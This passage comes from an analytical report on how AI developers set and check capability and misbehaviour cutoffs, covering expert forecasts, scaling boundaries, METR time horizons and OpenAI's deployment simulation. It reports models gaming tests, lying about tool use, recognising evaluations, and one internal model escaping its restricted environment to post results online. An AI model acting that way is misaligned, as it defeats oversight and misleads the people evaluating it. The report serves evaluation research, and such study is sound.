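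Murray and colleagues report other weaknesses. Some experts assumed the model could solve the exercise every time, while others assumed it had solved it once. Some felt drawn to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The researchers offer the results as indicative estimates for future models. They argue that more exercises of the same kind wouldn't help, since experts disagree about what the exercises mean, and recommend uplift studies, which leave less for experts to infer.

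*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole attack scenarios. Experts give a best guess and an interval for every parameter at five levels of capability, in two rounds spread over a longer time. Such scenarios often have tens of parameters, and 20 parameters would require 100 estimates per round. Errors also build up when the probabilities of a scenario's steps are multiplied. If three estimated probabilities are each off by a factor of 1.5, their product is typically off by a factor of about two when the errors are independent, but by a factor of 3.4 when they are all in the same direction. Experts who share a view of how useful AI models are will tend to err in the same direction.

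OpenAI relies on expert opinion for some cutoffs at its Critical level, which covers helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In one test, a model predicts how mutations change a protein's function, and the cutoff is an average R² of 0.60. In another, it predicts how well newly found bat coronaviruses enter cells, and the cutoff is 0.75 on a composite score. Internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts informed both cutoffs, and OpenAI calls the approach preliminary. Astra's best scores were 0.40 and 0.45, so either cutoff would have to be at least a third lower for Astra to reach it.

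Hong and colleagues' trial allows a rare check on this kind of judgement. In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI models and 27% would with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's interval, so the experts may have been right about the relative benefit. But the success rate they predicted for novices with AI models was about five times the actual rate.

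## Records across many models: whether a cutoff holds across tasks, model sizes and time

A developer with a new model and one test of a dangerous skill has few scores, but public test scores are available for thousands of earlier models. These records can serve as a proxy dataset, showing how high models of a given size have scored and how results on different tasks are related. They measure capability, nearly always on harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming, so applying them to a dangerous skill requires an assumption like the one behind partial pooling.

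### The top score at a given amount of computation

Researchers have known since about 2020 that a language model's average loss falls predictably as its developer trains it with more computation. By 2024, some had fitted similar trends to the test scores of models from many developers. But an average trend is of little use for setting a safety cutoff, because models trained with the same amount of computation can score very differently after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems.

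Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated a boundary instead of an average. For each test, it is the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training computation. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 more that they tested themselves. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's initial training, the boundary is

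*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor of *y*₀ to a ceiling of *y*₀ + *L*. The fitting procedure penalises each point by which a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point below it, so the best-fitting curve has about 2% of the models above it.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not using the highest score. It tends to rise as people train more models, even if nothing else changes, and it can come from a single odd model. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not look into the cause, but note that such spikes can reflect overfitting to a test or leaked answers. A safety evaluator can't discard an outlier so easily, since one model with a real dangerous skill may be enough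 to cause harm.

| Test | What it covers | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Mostly, after an early shift |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 53.9% | No |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42.4% | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |

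### Which ceilings moved

To test the boundaries on later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. The share of models above the boundary differed from the intended 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the sigmoid and 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored computation. On the four stable tests, the error stayed within 2 points.

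When the target is for 2% of models to exceed the boundary, an error of 2 points in the unsafe direction means that 4% exceed it, twice as many as intended. In the safe direction, the error can't be more than 2 points, because the share can't fall below zero. An average error of 2.2 points therefore implies that in some cases the share above the boundary was more than double the target.

The boundary also depends on fewer independent models than the total number of entries, because many entries share a base model. In the first period, ten base models account for 436 of the leaderboard entries, including 167 versions of Llama-3-8B. Two per cent of 436 is about nine models, several of which may share a base.

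The boundary moved most in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro still counted as stable because the stability test compares neighbouring periods at equal computation, while these figures compare models of equal size across the whole dataset. Developers have trained models of the same size on more and more text, which uses more computation. A cutoff set as a parameter count would therefore have gone out of date even on a knowledge test like MMLU-Pro.

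Post-training explains much of the difference between tests. It raised scores most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two tests whose boundaries shifted, and much less on the other four. The curve accounts only for initial training, so it misses later improvements. The boundary for a dangerous skill that depends mainly on stored knowledge might hold, as it did for MMLU-Pro, but the boundary for one that depends on long reasoning might shift, as it did for MATH Level 5.

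Most of the 2,400 newly tested models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026, stayed below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the advance came from the models trained with the most computation. But in the tests across periods, Zhang and colleagues compared only models within the range of computation that both periods covered. Those tests therefore provide no evidence about a model trained with more computation than any before it, which is the case a frontier developer most needs to forecast.

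### Recovering the boundary from fewer tests

Many tests of dangerous skills are too expensive to run on thousands of models, so Zhang and colleagues asked how few models would be enough. Their procedure picks models before testing, using only each model's size and training computation. It selects models that would most reduce the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and spreads the selection across the range of training computation so that no part of the curve depends on a few points.

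Boundaries fitted using about 20% of the full testing cost were nearly as accurate on later models as those fitted to all the data. On GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough. These percentages are based on the assumption that the cost of a test grows in proportion to the model's size. The method saves money only if a suitable population of models already exists.

### Do all the tests measure the same thing?

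A developer could rely on public scores more confidently if a few underlying abilities explained them all. Zhang and colleagues looked for these abilities using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Three combinations accounted for about 95% of the variation across the six tests, but only the first rose clearly with training computation.

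The remaining 5% of the variation could still matter. If all six scores vary equally, it equals 30% of the variation in a single test, so one test could measure a good deal of skill that the three factors miss. None of the six tests measures a dangerous skill directly. A limit on training computation would track only the first factor, and two models trained with equal computation could differ widely on the other two.

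Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works with single tasks instead of whole tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*))),

where *a* determines how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. Once many models have attempted the tasks, an evaluator can estimate a new model's ability from a few tasks of known difficulty. The method fails at the far end for the usual reason. If no model has ever solved a task, the records show that it is hard but not how hard.

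Demand-profile methods such as ADeLe rate each task on several scales, including the knowledge and reasoning it requires, and use these ratings to predict success on tasks no model has attempted. Vaccaro and colleagues describe each task with 18 numbers for a similar purpose. The ratings can help predict success on a dangerous task only if safe tasks have the same demands at a similar level.

### Measuring ability in hours

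METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a single property of each task, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling choices, gives the formula

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the item response formula with log *t* as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, which typically attempts each task eight times. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty similar exercises don't dominate the result. Solving the formula for a success rate *p* gives

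horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which imply a slope of about 0.58.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI models. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time, instead of assuming a straight line on a log scale. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and it predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alert threshold at 3 minutes would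 give hardly any warning before a cutoff at 30, even though the two look far apart.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks this long would solve all five in a random sample about a third of the time, so a perfect score on these five wouldn't distinguish it from a model that never fails. Repeating each task eight times doesn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks the suite happens to include.

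The published intervals reflect this shortage. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and explains that its upper limit was hard to find because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the results and refitting the curve. When a draw contains few of the long tasks a model failed, there is little evidence of where its success rate falls, and the estimated horizon becomes very long.

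METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of its measurements, gives a time horizon interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. If horizons double every four months, the two ends are almost 11 months of progress apart. A cutoff of 24 hours would lie well inside the interval, so the measurement could not show whether the model was above it.

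For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule mattered more than the number of tasks. The model cheated in some attempts, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. A developer has to choose the scoring rule before seeing the score, because otherwise it can pick the rule that puts the model on the side of the cutoff it prefers.

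### How much the modelling matters

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure unintentionally penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% beyond most of the data, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then examined other reasonable analytical choices. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the last three rows calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports for recent models.

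| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Replace the logistic curve with the alternative that lowers the estimate most | About 8 hours |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

Even the shortest tasks affect a 12-hour estimate. A steep logistic curve gives a strong model a near-certain chance of success on a one-minute task, so even a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit the data poorly. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR treated all the tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

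The choice of slope matters even more at low success rates. At the 10% rate in Gekker and colleagues' example, the formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 500 hours with the published figures and about 90 hours with the steeper curve. Both values are far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend more on the assumed curve than on the model's measured performance. An evaluator who cares about occasional success would do better to measure it directly, with repeated attempts at the longest tasks available.

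METR also used its records to test how well each curve predicts results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models, which is the limit of partial pooling, did best. This suggests that the differences between slopes fitted to single models are mostly noise. Because the families were left out at random, the test covers new kinds of task within the suite's range of lengths but doesn't show how well the curve predicts results on longer tasks.

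Most of METR's alternatives lower the estimates, but correcting one omission raises them. The length of a task comes from people who completed it, and those who gave up might have needed much longer. In an independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

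The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But it does change when models reach a fixed cutoff. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the trend itself. No one can test this unless METR releases more data.

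### Other kinds of work

Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like those in the suite. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, few penalise mistakes and none involves other agents. He also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people who supplied the human times. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. The horizon can still rank models, but these differences make it hard to interpret "12 hours" as 12 hours of anyone's job.

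OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures, each placed at the middle of its range on a log scale, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. These values are rough because each comes from only two points, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's trend, though the horizons themselves are much shorter. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 80% horizon is further from OpenAI's published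 success rates than the 50% horizon is, so it depends more on the assumed curve.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length, so a single cutoff in hours would group different capabilities together. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

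*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The estimated 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. This matters for oversight because people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The researchers had earlier fitted a trend to models released from 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that range in September 2026, so the trend had under-predicted within five months.

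METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success required judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is third-hand, but it would be roughly 18 times the October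 estimate from OpenAI's own research tasks. The tasks, models and methods all differ, so no single cause explains the gap.

### When a correlation across models breaks

If models that score well on a public test have also tended to score well on a test of a dangerous skill, a developer can use the public score of a similarly made model to predict its score on the other test. The correlation doesn't show that raising the public score would raise the dangerous skill, or that the relationship will hold under a new training method.

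Reinforcement learning is the training method most likely to break the link between a general test score and a dangerous skill. Developers use it most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and it warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A cutoff on a mathematics test would then give false alarms about skills that had lagged behind. If developers began to train intensively on a skill close to the dangerous one, the general score would no longer keep pace with that skill, and a dangerous model could score below the cutoff.

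A developer may also train on the proxy itself, on purpose or through leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in AIME 2025, a mathematics exam published in February 2025. They used 90 models' scores on an older test, MATH-500, to predict their AIME scores, then checked whether models released after the exam did better than predicted. Those models did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues do not rule out a modest effect. The comparison would also miss any inflation that raised both scores together, which is possible because all the models came out after MATH-500.

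METR faced the same question about Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to 7.2 when METR left out the 34 public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a few public tasks in AI research. On four of them, the previous version had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and the new one succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because the model is generally good at that type of problem. A few tasks therefore changed the estimate by about 40%, even without contamination.

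The pace of progress can also change. In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. It estimated that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). If a developer had used the old trend to set an alert threshold a year ahead of the cutoff, it would get only about six months' warning at the new pace, or four to eight months given the interval. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

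Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting breaks by counting how many new models exceed an old boundary, but this method is slow. If the true share of new models exceeding the boundary doubled from 2% to 4%, an evaluator would need about 400 new models for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Leaderboards of open models can supply that many, but frontier developers release far fewer.

A more direct check is to give the dangerous-capability test to some models that the proxy would have cleared. A developer might test every model above the alert threshold and a random sample of those below it. If 30 models from below the threshold all lacked the skill, up to about 10% of such models could still have it, by the rule of three. This bound would apply only to models made the same way as those 30.

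## Deployed systems: predicted rates compared with observed rates

A developer can check a predicted rate of misbehaviour against real use only after releasing the model, and outsiders seldom have the conversations needed. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public check. It compares predictions of how often three ChatGPT models would misbehave with their behaviour after release. All the rates in the study measure propensity rather than capability.

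### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In deployment simulation, researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about using a tool. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast rate for the candidate model. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's real replies.

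The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe only part of the models' use.

Using the same grader before and after release cancels some of its errors in the comparison but hides others. If the grader never notices some form of deception, the forecast and observed rates are both zero, so the forecast looks perfect. For deception and similar faults, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports that a monitor can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

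### The blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the researchers could have seen the outcomes first. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

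The table gives the five results with the largest errors and four others, with rates in cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the ratio of the forecast and observed rates, with the larger divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21, too low |
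| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5, too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0, too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5, too low |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2, too low |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4, too high |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2, too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04, too low |
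| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |

The median error for the 20 behaviours is about 1.5. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the same median for all the forecasts together and adds that tail errors can be "roughly 10x larger". That could mean errors of about 10 or about 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21.

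The direction of the errors matters more for safety. Nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. To keep 19 of the 20 observed rates below their cutoffs, a developer would have had to set each alert threshold at less than a third of its cutoff. Even that margin would not have been enough for the calculator behaviour. With a hypothetical cutoff of 20 per 100,000, the forecast of 1.7 would have been well below the alert threshold, but the observed rate would have been well above the cutoff.

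### Against simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. The first assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Simulation did no better than this method (*p* = 0.66) on the registered score, which measures how surprising the observed counts would be if a forecast were true. Simulation had looked slightly better until the researchers found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

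That one number could change the result because the score gives most weight to common behaviours. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much as the 3.5-fold miss on extremism. But the two methods are also close on other measures. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast's median error is also about 1.5, and its log-scale correlation with the observed rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for simulation. The correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report across all three releases is therefore weaker evidence for simulation than it looks, because some behaviours are more common than others in every model.

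Simulation is more useful when a rate changes. It predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which the no-change forecast could not do. It was also closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Selecting only these behaviours favours simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for each of them. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

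The other method compared with simulation was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where behaviour changed substantially (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). A forum post with the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes these percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change.

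Simulation predicted the rates themselves more accurately than the difficult prompts did on six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the rival method after seeing the outcomes. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, were not significantly more accurate than those of either rival method.

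### Errors from the simulation and errors from changing users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users have changed. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the observed rates came from the simulation. They measured the effect of the change in users by comparing this replay with the one that used older GPT-5.2 conversations.

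Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a difference OpenAI has since fixed.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the calculator result. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about three cases. Three cases are compatible with a true rate of up to four or five per 100,000, but not with 35.

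The limit of 2.5 is encouraging evidence that rates can carry over to new conversations, but the shift was small, since the GPT-5.2 conversations ended in January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones began in March, in the same product. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more over the weeks of a single release than between one release and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best source, and warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

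### The floor at one in 200,000

According to OpenAI, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This is because, at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

At the floor, the simulation would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires a rate of 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. Estimating a rate with a standard error of 20% requires about 25 cases, which in a sample of this size means a rate of 1 in 8,000. Seven of the 20 behaviours were rarer than that in GPT-5.4's real use.

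The lowest failure rate that a simulation can detect falls only in proportion to the number of conversations sampled. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. Replaying each old conversation many times would generate more replies but no new situations. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Extreme value forecasts could in principle estimate rates too low for the simulation to detect.

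The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. An automated search of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. If the search always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times, this rules out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, with 95% confidence. There is little evidence for that assumption. A retrospective test showed that the search would have found the calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

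The simulation could miss severe misuse even with more data, because people wrote the replayed messages to an older model. An attacker who learned that the new model could do more would ask for different things. None of the 20 categories is specific to help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Even if one were, a low rate might only mean that few people had asked. Deployment simulation therefore cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold.

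### Old public chats in place of recent private ones

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users agreed to have their chats published. Both the users and the period therefore differed from those of the forecast.

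The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts of average rates seem to stay fairly accurate under a real shift, whereas the tail forecasts were too low on WildChat prompts even without any shift.

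Forecast accuracy differed greatly between behaviours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analysed five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, unless they calculated the two averages differently. Either way, the errors were largest where WildChat least resembles current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few involved tools, which reweighting cannot correct.

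GPT-5.1 showed the calculator behaviour when tested with WildChat data, at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the original chats came from models that didn't behave this way. Proxy data such as WildChat can therefore expose a fault that depends mainly on the new model.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure the error in their WildChat estimates, 2.44, only because they had private data for comparison. An outsider who used WildChat to estimate rates for another company's model could not assume the same error. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. Published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misalignment, ranked 11 of these models in almost the same order, but Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common, minor faults. They had no production rates to check the results for the other developers'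 models.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently in a test than in real use simply because it can tell that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

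| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

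Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations it thinks are tests and in 1% of the others. An ordinary evaluation that it recognises 99% of the time would give a rate of 0.11%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate would be 0.95%, almost nine times as high. Adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce this error. The simulation would give almost exactly the real rate, because the model suspects a test about as often there as in real use.

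The first measure overstates the problem, however. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked to make the classification, and it often relied on obvious clues such as an exam-style question. The classification therefore doesn't show that the original model thought about being tested while it worked. Recognising a mathematics exam also need not change a model's answers. The risk for capability tests is that a model might deliberately do badly.

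Awareness was slightly lower in simulation than in real use. A reply to the forum post suggests that models become suspicious when tools fail or behave unexpectedly, and that this happens more often in real use.

### Coding agents and later models

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent changes files and contacts other systems. If an unreleased model had access to live systems, it could cause the harm that researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network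 services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not yet repeated the blinded check. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described its forecasts as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It did replay GPT-5.5's conversations using the same model, and found median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure only the realism of the simulation, because the model and the users stayed the same.

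OpenAI compared simulated use of GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated use of GPT-5.5, instead of with real use, and predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content. If the simulation halves every rate, the ratio between the two models is still correct. But a cutoff on the rate itself requires the absolute level, which the ratio doesn't give. OpenAI also tested each behaviour at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed.

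The most recent reported forecast covers more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pre-release tests can still miss problems that appear in new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had missed. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post results on a public website. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. Simulating a single reply would be unlikely to reveal behaviour that develops over hours of work.

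No independent team appears to have replicated the GPT-5.4 comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the paper's figures without testing them. The closest work at another company is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations with customer-service agents before release. The bank uses simulation to catch faults such as failed tool calls, and relies on live evaluation to make deployment decisions. Its engineers say the value of simulation lies in supporting development, "not in perfectly reproducing production".

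## Developers' reports: how cutoffs are set, crossed and stated with uncertainty

Developers explain their safety decisions in two kinds of document. A safety framework, published in advance, defines capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. A system card, released with a model, reports test results and states which thresholds the company thinks the model has reached. Few thresholds are numerical, so someone has to judge whether the results show that the model has the ability the framework describes.

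### Forms of cutoff

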